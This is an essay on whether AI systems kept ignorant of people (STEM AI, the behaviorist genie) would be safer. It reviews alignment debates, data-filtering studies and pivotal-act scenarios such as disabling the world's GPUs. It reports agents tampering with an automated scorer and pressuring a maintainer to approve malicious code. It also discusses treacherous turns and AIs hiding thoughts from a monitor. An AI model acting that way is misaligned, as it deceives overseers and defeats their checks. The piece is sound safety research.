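Shah and Garrabrant had a more technical version of this dispute in the discussion after the vote. Shah cited an early experiment on iterated amplification in which simple programs replaced the human helpers. An AI in training has no incentive to manipulate such programs. If a person took their place and gave exactly the same feedback, the training would proceed exactly as before, so Shah asked where an incentive to manipulate the person would come from. Garrabrant granted that for simple examples the switch to a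 person would make no practical difference, unless the AI worked out that it was dealing with a person and changed its behaviour. But he thought that training an AI to predict people's answers on a wide range of questions gives it an incentive to learn how to manipulate them, even if it has no incentive to manipulate them yet, because the two skills are so similar. He said he might change his mind if someone convinced him that the training doesn't reward predicting people in general, or that predicting people is different enough from manipulating them. Shah doubted that any approach could make thinking about humans completely useless to an AI, since it could probably learn something just from the fact that humans had decided to build it.

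### Forbidding all thought about people

By 2021 Garrabrant was using "close" in a different sense. He still thought an AI that models people might slip into manipulating them, but he cared more about whether an observer could tell modeling from manipulation.

Garrabrant argued that overseers only need a boundary that keeps the bad behaviour out and leaves enough good behaviour inside to get the world through the danger. If an AI thought only about better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers, and never about humans, agency or the wider world, that boundary might be clear enough for people to police, even if the AI was much stronger than they were. The boundary would also exclude plenty of harmless thinking, but he accepted this because he saw no way to separate safe from dangerous thinking about people.

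That line would be hard to draw. Suppose an AI has to tell an engineer that a new magnet may crack when it cools. To explain this well, it considers what the engineer already knows, which words might mislead and what the engineer will probably ask next. It would consider the same things to hide the problem. One reader of the exchange noted that there is no sharp boundary between good and bad ways of dealing with people, as with clear communication and manipulative persuasion. In a subject without people in it, tricking the judge looks quite different from mastering the subject, so the trickery may be easier to notice.

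A ban on human models would also make an AI easier to monitor. Suppose a tool flags each step in which an AI thinks about people. If a physics AI takes 10,000 steps in a day and the tool flags five, someone can stop the AI and read all five. If a marketing AI takes as many steps, the tool may flag 9,000, nearly all harmless, and the overseers would again have to judge the AI's motives.

No such tool exists, and Garrabrant estimated that a good attempt at one would take perhaps twenty years of work. Elsewhere in the conversation, he said that training would produce "giant spaghetti code that we don't understand". When an audience member concluded that overseers wouldn't be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about agency, he said he was exaggerating a little and that maybe researchers could solve the problem.

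A commenter under the essay objected that if developers could control so finely what an AI knows, many familiar safety problems would disappear anyway, because developers could leave out whatever was dangerous. Someone replied that this was the attraction, since developers could avoid deception and much of the difficulty of human values in their earliest powerful AIs, when they have little time and no experience. The reply conceded that nobody knew how to state precisely what it means to restrict an AI to certain subjects of thought. Much of the safety that supporters hope to get from an AI's ignorance would therefore depend on a method of control that they don't yet have.

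Strict enforcement could also backfire. Another commenter suggested that useful AIs may need some human modelling, and that developers who push hard to reduce it may end up with less of it but in implicit forms that are hard to understand. If developers train an AI until their detector finds no thoughts about people, they may have removed the thoughts or taught the AI to represent them in a way the detector misses, and they couldn't tell which from the detector's results.

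Shah was more hopeful about oversight and had in mind methods such as training an AI on cases built to make it misbehave, looking inside a network for signs of deception, and testing what the AI would have done in other circumstances. If these methods work well enough, overseers can tell honest from manipulative thinking, and Garrabrant's boundary forbids far more than necessary. The two men disagreed about how good such methods will become, and neither claimed to have proof.

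### What overseers would give up

Process feedback is the most direct way for people to influence how an AI reasons, but it also teaches the AI about the people who give it. Developers who want to keep human models out of an AI would have to use little or none of this feedback, giving up one safety measure for another.

Suppose a simulator scores an AI's magnet designs, and a flaw in the simulator gives one impossible shape a very high score. An AI that gets feedback only on results will learn to produce that shape. A physicist who reads the AI's reasoning might notice that the design depends on something no real metal does, and mark it down before anyone builds it. Without the physicist, the developers would discover the problem only by using a better simulator or building the magnet.

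The AI must also learn to reason. If people don't show it how, a search has to find ways of reasoning that work, which Garrabrant compared to evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, a search for whatever solves physics problems might produce an AI that solves them by an alien method or in pursuit of another goal. This undercuts the argument from unexpected agents, because such an agent might arise from a search through a wide range of possible reasoners, and leaving out human guidance widens that range.

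Garrabrant acknowledged all of this. When Shah described the danger as an AI whose reasoning could be wild because nobody had given feedback on it, Garrabrant said that, put like that, it might obviously be the larger risk, but he didn't know. He also backed away from saying which approach was riskier on average. He thought the risks differed in kind, since people may not understand how an AI without human models reasons, and can't tell what an AI with human models is doing with its knowledge of them. He considered the risks of the approach without human models more uncertain, and thought further work might show them to be lower than they looked.

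That is a reasonable case for studying both approaches, but it is much weaker than the claim that an AI is safer if it knows little about people. The best-known defender of that stronger claim had stopped insisting on it.

### Two incidents from 2026

Most of this debate took place before AI agents could do much harm on their own. By the summer of 2026 they could, and we can now examine two incidents to see which harms required a model of people.

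Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised the August report by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report, the agents most often joined in to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. *Incident Report*, published the same month by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that pressured a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute could not yet say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

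The agent needed some model of what might persuade people in order to put pressure on the maintainer, and an AI without one could hardly have tried. This is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared. But the agent's knowledge of people wasn't enough to get the code approved, and a human reviewer was a good safeguard.

The attack on Hugging Face fits their argument less well. The agents were mainly trying to fool a program, which has no psychology to exploit. An AI could in principle want to fool an automated scorer without knowing that humans exist. These agents did know about humans, because they came from language models trained on human writing, and that knowledge may well have helped them navigate systems that people had built. The incident therefore shows that removing the motive to deceive people would have left the main motive in place, but not that an AI without human models could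 have carried out the attack.

This is a particular problem for STEM AI, because developers who give up human feedback have to rely on automated scorers instead, much as the magnet designers rely on their simulator. Giving up human feedback would protect the AI's reviewers from manipulation, but it would also give the AI more reasons to cheat the scorers.

### As the AI becomes more capable

Shah mostly accepted that an AI only somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it knew little about them. He was thinking of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its operators and then does so. To succeed, the AI has to predict what its operators will notice and how they will respond, and an AI that has hardly thought about people would probably get this wrong.

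But when he imagined the AI becoming smarter without limit, he found the version without human models much more frightening than iterated amplification. He thought it reasonable to worry that the AI might have goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such an AI would have a reason to learn about the world outside its task, including the people in it. A very capable AI could learn about them quickly and then carry out its treacherous turn. By then it would no longer be ignorant of people, but its developers would never have taught it to care about what people want. With iterated amplification, its developers could at least hope that they had succeeded in teaching it to help.

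Experiments on small networks that learn to predict unfamiliar agents from a few observations make it easier to believe that an AI could learn about people quickly, though people are far harder to predict than anything in a grid world. How quickly it could learn also depends on what it can observe. An AI that runs a laboratory, orders supplies and reads the replies has much more to learn from than one that only sees equations. One commenter expected little danger of a catastrophe from AIs that don't operate in the real world, but an AI that does would probably learn about people sooner or later.

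Garrabrant did not dispute the point. He said he definitely didn't want people to rely on such an AI forever, because they would eventually have to get human values into the future, and an AI that knows nothing about those values can't do that. He agreed that he was in a sense postponing the problem, and Shah had no objection to that.

The safety argument therefore holds, at best, over a limited range of ability. The AI has to be capable enough to make a pivotal act possible, but not so capable that it could work out what people are like as soon as it had a reason to. When Shah and Garrabrant briefly discussed how much intelligence one such plan would take, Garrabrant thought it might or might not need an AI far beyond superhuman level, and both said they had no good way of judging.

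## Whether a highly capable AI can be trained without learning about people

The safety argument matters only if somebody can build the AI it describes, and researchers have sketched two designs. The behaviorist genie restricts which models of minds an AI may use. STEM AI restricts what the AI learns from and has overseers monitor what it thinks about.

### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

On Arbital, a genie is an AI that carries out its operators' orders. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would understand materials and machines very well but could model minds only crudely. The name recalls the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. The restriction might also cover the genie's own mind, which would make self-improvement harder.

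Yudkowsky saw two broad ways to build such a genie. In the first, the genie would detect when a problem was turning into a problem about minds, and would then use only a permitted set of models. It might even be able to rewrite its own code. But its builders would need a test to certify that a computation isn't a person. The test would have to be free of loopholes and still pass enough harmless computations for the genie to get any work done.

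The second way is to use only algorithms that the builders fully understand, rule out self-improvement, and never give the AI much ability to model people. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI took it up, and refuse to approve the manipulation of programmers. Yudkowsky warned that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI kept trying to start a new line of thought about people every second.

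Neither way suits neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, so they don't know what algorithm they end up with, and they have no obvious place in it to separate reasoning about matter from reasoning about minds. Christiano commented under the entry that he could imagine the idea becoming relevant, but he thought this so unlikely that researchers should consider it only after they run out of urgent things to think about.

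STEM AI is closer to how developers work. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which partly show what happens inside a network, to check that the model wasn't modeling anything beyond those problems.

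Hubinger thought that the best possible STEM AI, judged purely by its score on the problems, would probably be dangerous, because its goals would conflict with people's. The plan therefore depends on training never producing that AI, which the sandbox alone doesn't guarantee. An AI that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build a second AI that thinks about everything else. Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any goal-directed search, or they could make sure that any such search aimed only at completing the current step. He hoped that both would be easier without human models, because an AI that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

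He also asked whether STEM AI could compete with other kinds of AI. The cost of training would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, which nobody knew in 2020. He thought that confining an advanced AI to science could massively limit its usefulness, although its work on protein folding or nanotechnology might bring greater economic benefits than any other form of AI. He added that STEM AI, unlike the other proposals on his list, couldn't help with alignment research, because that research would require thinking about people.

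### Learning without a human judge

An AI can't improve at a task without feedback on how well it has done. If that feedback doesn't come from people, it might come from the rules of a game, a simulator or a proof checker.

The classic case is Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 by self-play, without studying any human games. Its network started out choosing moves more or less at random. The program played both sides of each game, and at each turn it looked ahead to find a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ended, the rules determined who won. The program then adjusted the network to predict the result better from each position and to make it more likely to suggest the moves that the search favored. A better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated over millions of games.

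For a physical problem, a simulator can take the place of the rules. The AI proposes a design, the simulator calculates how it would behave, and the AI receives the result as a score. It learns whatever physics the simulator contains, including any mistakes. An AI can also learn from measurements. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on shapes that scientists had worked out in laboratories. In the 2021 conversation, Shah cited AlphaFold as evidence that an AI can do superhuman science without human models. But he would have bet that an AI could not be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from humans.

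Donald Hobson, an audience member, pointed out that a computer with unlimited power could play perfect Go by trying every possible sequence of moves, so AlphaGo Zero is a clever shortcut to something brute force could do in principle. Garrabrant hoped that a STEM AI could become very good at problems of this kind, and that people could turn questions like how to build a quantum computer into mathematical ones. He didn't know how to get from there to reliable brain-scanning technology. Go comes with a complete set of rules, but somebody would have to write the equivalent for each piece of engineering, which he called "super hard".

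Mathematics already has such rules. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks. The user enters one step at a time, and Lean updates the list of remaining goals. At the end, a core program called the kernel verifies the whole proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind turned this into something like a game for its system, AlphaProof. At each turn, AlphaProof is given the remaining goals and chooses the next step. It loses one point for each step, so training favors short proofs. If a theorem splits into two parts that need three and five more steps, the score is −5, counting only the longer part, rather than −8 for both. AlphaProof is also given statements that may be false, and it learns from disproving them.

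At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest. Together with a second system for geometry, it reached the score of a silver medallist, though it needed days of computation. No human had to judge its proofs in training. Lean rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, so AlphaProof would gain nothing from learning what mathematicians find convincing.

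### What the systems knew before they started

Before AlphaProof began to learn from its own attempts, however, Hubert and colleagues trained its network on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, by having it predict each next token. They then had it imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The problems it went on to attempt also came from people. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million of them into Lean, in many variants, to make some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were not faithful to the original, but this mattered little because the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

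Go needs none of this preparation, partly because every game begins from the same empty board, while mathematics has no single starting position that leads to all the others. It is also much harder to succeed at mathematics by accident. If two players move at random in Go, one of them will still win, so even an untrained network has something to learn from. But if a theorem's proof needs ten steps, and only one of 1,000 possible commands works at each step, a random attempt has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of success. At a billion attempts a second, finding the proof would take about 30 trillion years on average.

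A blank system could start with theorems that take one step to prove, where it would succeed once in 1,000 tries, and then move on to longer proofs. So the calculation doesn't prove that learning mathematics without human text is impossible, but it helps explain why a developer who wants results would start from human text.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) went a step further in *Absolute Zero* and removed the human-written problems. One language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees part of this and has to work out the rest, which may be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. The computer checks the answer by running code.

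The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always gets a problem right or always gets it wrong. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved in two attempts out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. This encourages the proposer to set problems that are hard but that the solver can sometimes solve.

A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model that had practised on problems selected by people. Its average on the mathematics tests alone rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

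The "zero" in the title refers to the practice problems. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which had already learned from huge amounts of human writing. After its practice with code, the Llama version once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". We can infer little about what the model would do from one odd passage, but a system that had learned nothing about humans couldn't have written it.

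*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examines how much of the improvement came from the practice and how much was already in the model. It compares two of these trained models with the models they started from, giving each one many attempts at the same problems. An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose the original model solves problems A and B on 5% of attempts each, while the trained model solves A on 60% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 30% and the original 5%. With 100 attempts at each, the original has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving any given one of the two at least once, while the trained model still solves only A.

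The real results leaned the same way. The trained models did better with few attempts and the originals did better with many, although the second difference was small enough to be chance. Chae and colleagues concluded that this kind of self-play makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach and doesn't give it new ones. If so, the reasoning ability came largely from the original training on human text. The study covered one method and two small models, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of larger ones.

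AlphaProof is evidence in the other direction. After its main training, which took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's specialised chips running for 20 days, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Practice against a strict checker seems to have made it much more capable than what it learned from people did. Human text may therefore matter more for getting such a system started than for how capable it can become, but neither DeepMind's team nor Zhao's tried to start without it.

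### Taking people out of the training text

Developers who need human text could try to remove the parts that are about people. Nobody has reported doing this for a STEM AI, but researchers have removed other subjects with surprising success.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They made a list of suspicious terms and discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, had much less knowledge of dangerous biology and showed no visible loss of general ability. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this text as models that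 had received their safeguards only after training.

But when a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used the passage without difficulty. This is a serious problem for STEM AI, because filtering controls only what an AI learns in training, and an AI that helps run a laboratory will keep reading afterward. If its operators send it instructions, complaints and jokes, it may be able to infer a good deal about them from those alone.

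Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They were partly inspired by the language model GPT-2, which had unexpectedly learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

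They also found that an ordinary model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power that their largest filtered model used to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents, it needed about one-thirtieth. Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for its use on much bigger ones. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

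Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, and these models learned to refuse them better than an unfiltered one did. So an AI may be able to recognise a forbidden subject without knowing much about it. This would be useful for STEM AI, whose overseers want it to stop when a problem starts to involve people.

Medicine is a much easier subject to remove than people, though. A physics textbook may never mention psychology, but its explanations reflect the predictable ways in which readers get confused. The earlier finding that a network can identify the writer of a science question suggests that some of this information would survive any filter that works by topic. A stricter developer could use only formal proofs and measurements, but there are far fewer of them. Even in mathematics, people have put many orders of magnitude fewer problems into Lean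 by hand than they have written in ordinary language.

One commenter on the 2019 essay thought that practically all our concepts are implicitly human, with the possible exception of quantum field theory. Another replied that the aim was to avoid particular dangers, and that a definition under which only fundamental physics is safe must be wrong. That reply is sensible, because a STEM AI that thinks of a bridge as a bridge rather than a cloud of particles is using a human concept, but one that doesn't help it deceive anyone.

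### The route that developers took

In 2021 Garrabrant suspected that safety researchers had pushed the field towards human models, and that without their influence AI would have developed more along the lines he favoured. Shah thought that developers would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down exactly what to reward. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

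They also disagreed about how much an AI has to learn from people's reasoning. Shah thought that every bit of good decision-making that developers supply makes training faster, and that people are a rich source of these. Garrabrant wasn't sure that an AI could learn much more from how people actually reason than from their ideas about how one should reason.

Developments so far support Shah's view. Today's leading AI systems are language models that learned mathematics and science from human writing, and they learned a great deal about people in the process.

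This makes STEM AI harder to justify than it was in 2020, because a developer who excludes most human writing now has to match systems trained on all of it. But it doesn't prove that scientific ability and knowledge of people have to come together. A system that learns from everything people write will pick up both, but the filtering experiments suggest that developers can separate at least some subjects.

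### How many bits a task needs

Shah argues that an AI needs information about people's wishes to be useful. This gives a more general reason to expect a loss, one that would apply even if training data were no obstacle. Suppose an AI has 1,024 equally likely ways to behave and people want only one of them. Each bit of information about their wishes halves the number of candidates, so ten bits identify the right one (1,024 / 2¹⁰ = 1). A specification with only seven bits leaves 1,024 / 2⁷ = 8 candidates, and an AI that chooses among them at random does what people want one time in eight. When some behaviours are more likely than others, entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, replaces the count.

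The AI also has to interpret the bits correctly. Shah counted "other things being equal, prefer actions with little impact" as only a few bits. If the AI treats this as a complete instruction, it will do nothing. He preferred methods like the one that infers Alice's wishes from her unbroken vase, because they supply more bits, which the AI treats as evidence.

Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*, to show how much usefulness an AI could lose without human models. But Samantha's job is to understand one man, so she would be useless without a human model. A technical task may require far less information about people.

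One reason is that many different results may be good enough. If 128 of the 1,024 behaviours are acceptable, the AI needs only log₂(1,024 / 128) = 3 bits to find one. When the task is to prove a theorem, any valid proof will usually do, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid without any information about the person who asked for it.

Besides, many of the bits aren't about people. Suppose an AI has 1,024 designs for a magnet. The required field strength rules out all but 64 of them, the budget leaves 16, and the size of the laboratory leaves 8. That takes seven bits, all of which can come from instruments and a price list. The engineers can then supply the last three bits by picking one of the eight designs themselves, and the AI doesn't need to find out why they chose it.

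Shah argued that most research that seems to avoid human models, such as work on confining an AI or limiting its side effects, shows only how to make the AI safe, and that the AI would still need human models to be useful. He thought tools with clear formal specifications might be an exception, though he expected their usefulness to have an upper limit. STEM AI is close to being such a tool, so the disagreement is largely about how high that limit is.

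The reply is harder to defend for larger problems. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs and the specification supplies 70 bits, 2³⁰ remain, which is about a billion and too many for the engineers to look through. The AI will choose whichever scores best on the written requirements, not one at random. That may be a design with a cheap coolant that slowly poisons the staff, because nobody thought to forbid it.

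The engineers could add a rule about poisons, which would give the AI some information about human bodies but almost none about human minds. Much of the missing information in engineering is probably of this kind, and people can supply it if they think of it in time. A longer list of physical requirements won't be enough where success depends on what people believe or enjoy, as with a school or a new city's transit system.

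## Whether science and engineering alone could be decisive

A pivotal act has to work in a world full of people, so a developer who built a STEM AI would still need to find a decisive use for it. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted in *Thoughts on Human Models* that they didn't know what that use would be. They thought that giving everyone, or a few people, access to such a system would not obviously produce a future that matched those people's values.

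A STEM AI has little information about what people would find useful, so somebody has to turn a vague aim like "end the danger from unsafe AI" into a problem that an engineer could state without mentioning people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought people would have to do this themselves, or with the help of other systems that don't model people either.

When Shah reviewed the essay after the vote, he wanted to hear of scenarios in which people use an AI without human models and the future goes well as a result. He knew of two, had serious qualms about both, and didn't know whether anyone endorsed either as a plan.

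### Who has to understand people

We can divide a pivotal act into four stages: choosing the plan, building the technology, using it among people who react, and keeping the result safe afterwards. At each stage, we can ask whether the AI has to understand people or whether its operators can do that for it.

The ban on human models applies only to the AI. Its operators have been predicting other people all their lives and can use what they know. An act may therefore depend on understanding people at three of the four stages and still be possible with a STEM AI, provided that ordinary human understanding is good enough. The plan fails if the AI itself needs a model of people, or if the problem is too hard for the operators without its help.

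An AI may need people even to build the technology. In another discussion, someone suggested that an AI meant only to build nanotechnology might need to think only about small physical structures. A commenter asked how it could work efficiently, since it would presumably need a human operator as soon as something unexpected happened. The commenter thought this would make it "a really fancy hammer" and not a general AI.

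The commenter is probably right about some surprises and wrong about others. The AI can revise its physics if a material cracks at a temperature where the simulation predicted it would hold. It has no useful way to think about a shipment delayed by a strike at the supplier, though, so a person has to step in. Such an AI could still be enough for a pivotal act, but somebody would have to know what to use it for.

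### A mission to Mars

Sending people to Mars looks like almost pure engineering, which makes it a good first test. Suppose the operators have already chosen it as their plan. The AI would design the engines, calculate the route and work out how to keep the crew alive. A person uses about 0.8 kg of oxygen a day, so four people on a 900-day mission need

4 × 0.8 × 900 = 2,880 kg.

If the life-support system recovers 95% of that, the ship has to supply the missing 5%, or 144 kg, plus a reserve. If a better design recovers 98%, the 144 kg falls to about 58 kg. To make this improvement, the AI needs to know something about human bodies, but not what an astronaut believes or wants.

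Facts about the crew are harder to keep out of the design. Four people have to live together in a small cabin for about two and a half years, so they must be able to stand each other. The operators could choose them without the AI, since space agencies have long experience of choosing crews. But the operators would also have to notice if the AI designed an alarm that a tired person would ignore. They could test the cabin with volunteers and send the AI new requirements, such as a louder alarm or a larger switch. Each correction would tell the AI a little about people, though hardly enough to help it deceive anyone.

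Getting permission depends entirely on dealing with people. The operators need money, a launch licence and the consent of a government whose voters may prefer to spend the money on hospitals. An AI that designs a cheaper rocket makes their case easier, but the operators still have to persuade people to accept it.

People who plan real missions have a very different kind of AI in mind. An appendix to the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) anticipates that language models will soon take in all human digital knowledge, and that better hardware will probably let them run locally. A local model would suit a crew whose messages to Earth take about 3 to 22 minutes each way. A developer who used a STEM AI for the mission instead would give up a useful assistant for the sake of safety.

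Even if all this went well, reaching Mars would not be a pivotal act. AI developers on Earth would be in the same position as before, just as they would be if someone cured cancer. A self-sufficient settlement would be a much larger achievement, and might preserve humanity through an asteroid impact or a pandemic. But a hostile AI that had taken over Earth would also have rockets, and the settlers might build an unsafe AI of their own. The mission would not be pivotal mainly because its success would leave the danger from AI in place, and knowing more about people would not change that.

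### Disabling the world's AI hardware

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, destroying all the world's GPUs, addresses the danger directly, since developers train and run most AI systems on these chips. In 2022 he wrote that a pivotal act would have to be roughly that drastic. He said he wasn't advocating this. He chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power required, because he thought every real candidate he knew of was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss in public.

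The example is a helpful illustration of scale. Nobody can train a large neural network without many chips, so other developers would have to stop for a time whether or not they agreed with the operators, whereas a Mars landing would give them no reason to stop.

The difficulty would come from people's reactions. The same kinds of chip run games, medical research and weather forecasts, and their owners would want to know who had attacked them. Governments might treat the loss as an act of war. The operators would have to predict, without the STEM AI's help, how several governments would respond at once to an unprecedented event. Yudkowsky himself thought that working in such a complicated environment would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

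The result might not last either. People would still know how to make chips, and they would have a strong reason to start again. Suppose that it took them five years. Suppose also that the next group to build a very powerful AI would have had a 20% chance of doing it safely, and that each year of safety research adds four percentage points. The delay then raises the chance to

20% + 5 × 4% = 40%.

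But if the research stops while governments spend those five years fighting over who was responsible, the chance is still 20% at the end. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the value of a delay depends on how people use it. To prevent rebuilding permanently, the operators would have to watch factories and laboratories worldwide, which is closer to governing than to engineering.

Some people hoped for a weak pivotal act, in which an AI too weak to be dangerous does something that people can't already do without AI, and so prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had named such an act because none exists. In his view, any AI that could stop half a dozen other developers would be working in a dangerous subject at a dangerous level of ability.

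This is a serious problem for STEM AI, though it doesn't settle the matter. A STEM AI wouldn't be weak, and its supporters hope that its ignorance of people would make it safe anyway. Someone who shares that hope can accept Yudkowsky's claim about weak AIs and still look for an act that needs great scientific ability and little else. The failure to find one so far is some evidence that none exists, but not strong evidence if the people searching have reasons to keep their best ideas private.

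Yudkowsky's claim does matter for the choice of act. If every sufficient act requires an AI far more capable than people, the operators would be relying on the AI's ignorance of humans at a level of capability where that ignorance offers little protection.

### Nuclear weapons in 1800

At the end of the 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah, members of the audience discussed whether science alone could give someone that much power. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted it. It seemed to him that an AI that couldn't interact with people would be uncompetitive and unable to take over the world or solve the whole alignment problem. He found Garrabrant's suggestion of using such an AI to work out brain scanning helpful but not fully convincing, and asked for another plausible example.

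Shah agreed that such an AI would probably be uncompetitive. He thought somebody might still find a way to use great scientific knowledge to take over the world, but he would bet against it except in some pretty weird scenario. He wavered over whether he would bet at 99% confidence, and decided that was probably a bit too high.

Ben Pace, who was reading out the audience's questions, was more optimistic. He imagined being the first person to invent nuclear weapons, around 1800. He thought he could tell various stories in which an advanced technology, not necessarily a weapon, gave its inventor a strategic advantage. Shah replied that such a story seemed hard to construct unless the inventor already belonged to a major power.

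History supports Shah here. Chemists discovered uranium in 1789, but in 1800 nobody had isolated the metal, and there were no power stations. When the United States built nuclear weapons in the 1940s, the project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. An inventor in 1800 with perfect knowledge of the physics would have needed mines, factories, trained workers and many years of funding. In practice, the inventor would have had to persuade a government to back the work before having anything to show it, and the government would then have controlled the weapon.

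The period after 1945 is a partial test of what happens after a technical breakthrough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union didn't accept the proposal and tested its own weapon in 1949. American leaders never found a way to turn their enormous advantage into a lasting barrier against rivals. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had few bombs at first, and a larger advantage might have produced a different result.

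To remove that limitation, Hobson imagined a magic map on which he could press any city to blow it up. He wouldn't need to manufacture anything, and no one could defend against it. He still couldn't see how to use it to take over the world without massive collateral damage, and on reflection he couldn't really see how to do it even with that damage.

An owner with the map has nothing left to build, but must still get billions of people to do something, or to stop doing it, when the only available threat is to kill many of them. Some would refuse, others would pretend to comply, and the owner couldn't tell from the map who was secretly training an AI in a basement. More physical power can't substitute here for knowing what people are doing and having some of them willing to cooperate.

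Pace agreed that the straightforward story with nuclear weapons sounded fairly unethical. He thought there were probably better ways, in which someone provides so much value that they are effectively in charge of how the world goes. A cheap cure for many diseases or a new source of energy might provide that much value. This approach would avoid the violence but require even more cooperation from other people, who would have to want the product, pay for it and allow its sale.

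### Garrabrant's world with one hard computation

Garrabrant admitted that he couldn't give Byrnes a good story based on today's physics, so he described a hypothetical world instead. People there could solve their problems by running HCH, in which a person consults copies of themselves, if they had enough computing power. A loophole in that world's physics gives unlimited computing power to anyone who can invert one particular hash.

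A hash function turns an input into a short string of bits. It is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse, so someone who sees only the output can do little but guess inputs. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible 256-bit inputs, and a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need roughly 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. To reverse the hash, an AI would therefore have to discover new mathematics, but anyone could check its answer almost instantly by hashing it.

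The problem is ideal for a STEM AI because operators can state it completely without mentioning people, and no reviewer has to judge whether an answer merely looks good. Operators also know what they want the computing power for, so the AI doesn't have to choose the plan. Nobody needs to buy a product or grant permission, though governments would certainly take an interest if they heard about the discovery.

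Garrabrant told the story to show that the difficulty depends on how the world happens to be. If he can describe a world in which narrow scientific ability is decisive, then the nature of intelligence doesn't rule it out. Whether our own physics and technology offer anything similar is a separate, empirical question. The argument is sound, but it shows only that STEM AI could be enough in some possible world. It gives no reason to think STEM AI would be enough in ours, because one can describe a world in which almost any action has almost any effect.

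He also saw that the plan could fail even in his own story, since an AI might not be able to invert the hash without thinking about agents. He hoped it might learn to direct its effort without a concept of itself, but he didn't know whether that would be enough.

The last stage still depends on people. Unlimited computing power would be extremely dangerous if it became generally available, because anyone could then train an AI of any size. The operators would need to use it before others copied them, and for something that made the world safer. Garrabrant's answer was HCH, so in his story the computation only supplies the power and the good judgement comes from a person.

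### The strategy that people would have to supply

In these examples, people choose the goal and handle everyone else's reactions, while the AI provides a capability. Shah argued in 2019 that this is the only possible arrangement if the AI can't consider how society will respond to its actions. Choosing a plan means comparing possible futures, which differ mostly in what other people do. A STEM AI can estimate how much a new factory would produce, but not whether a rival would bomb it, copy it or offer to buy it.

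People are used to making such choices, so the arrangement isn't hopeless. But they aren't especially good at predicting how the world will react to something new, and after a pivotal act almost everything would be new. So the operators need a technology powerful enough that even a mediocre strategy would work. A more powerful technology requires a more capable AI, though, which weakens the argument that the AI is safe. An AI that understood people might allow the operators to succeed with a much less powerful technology.

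Shah added that research on safety without human models would matter mainly before the pivotal act, when the developer still has to rely on the AI. Any restriction must therefore leave the AI capable enough to help carry out the act. An AI in a sealed room that answers only "yes" or "no" may be very safe, but people still need a way to get an overwhelming technology out of it.

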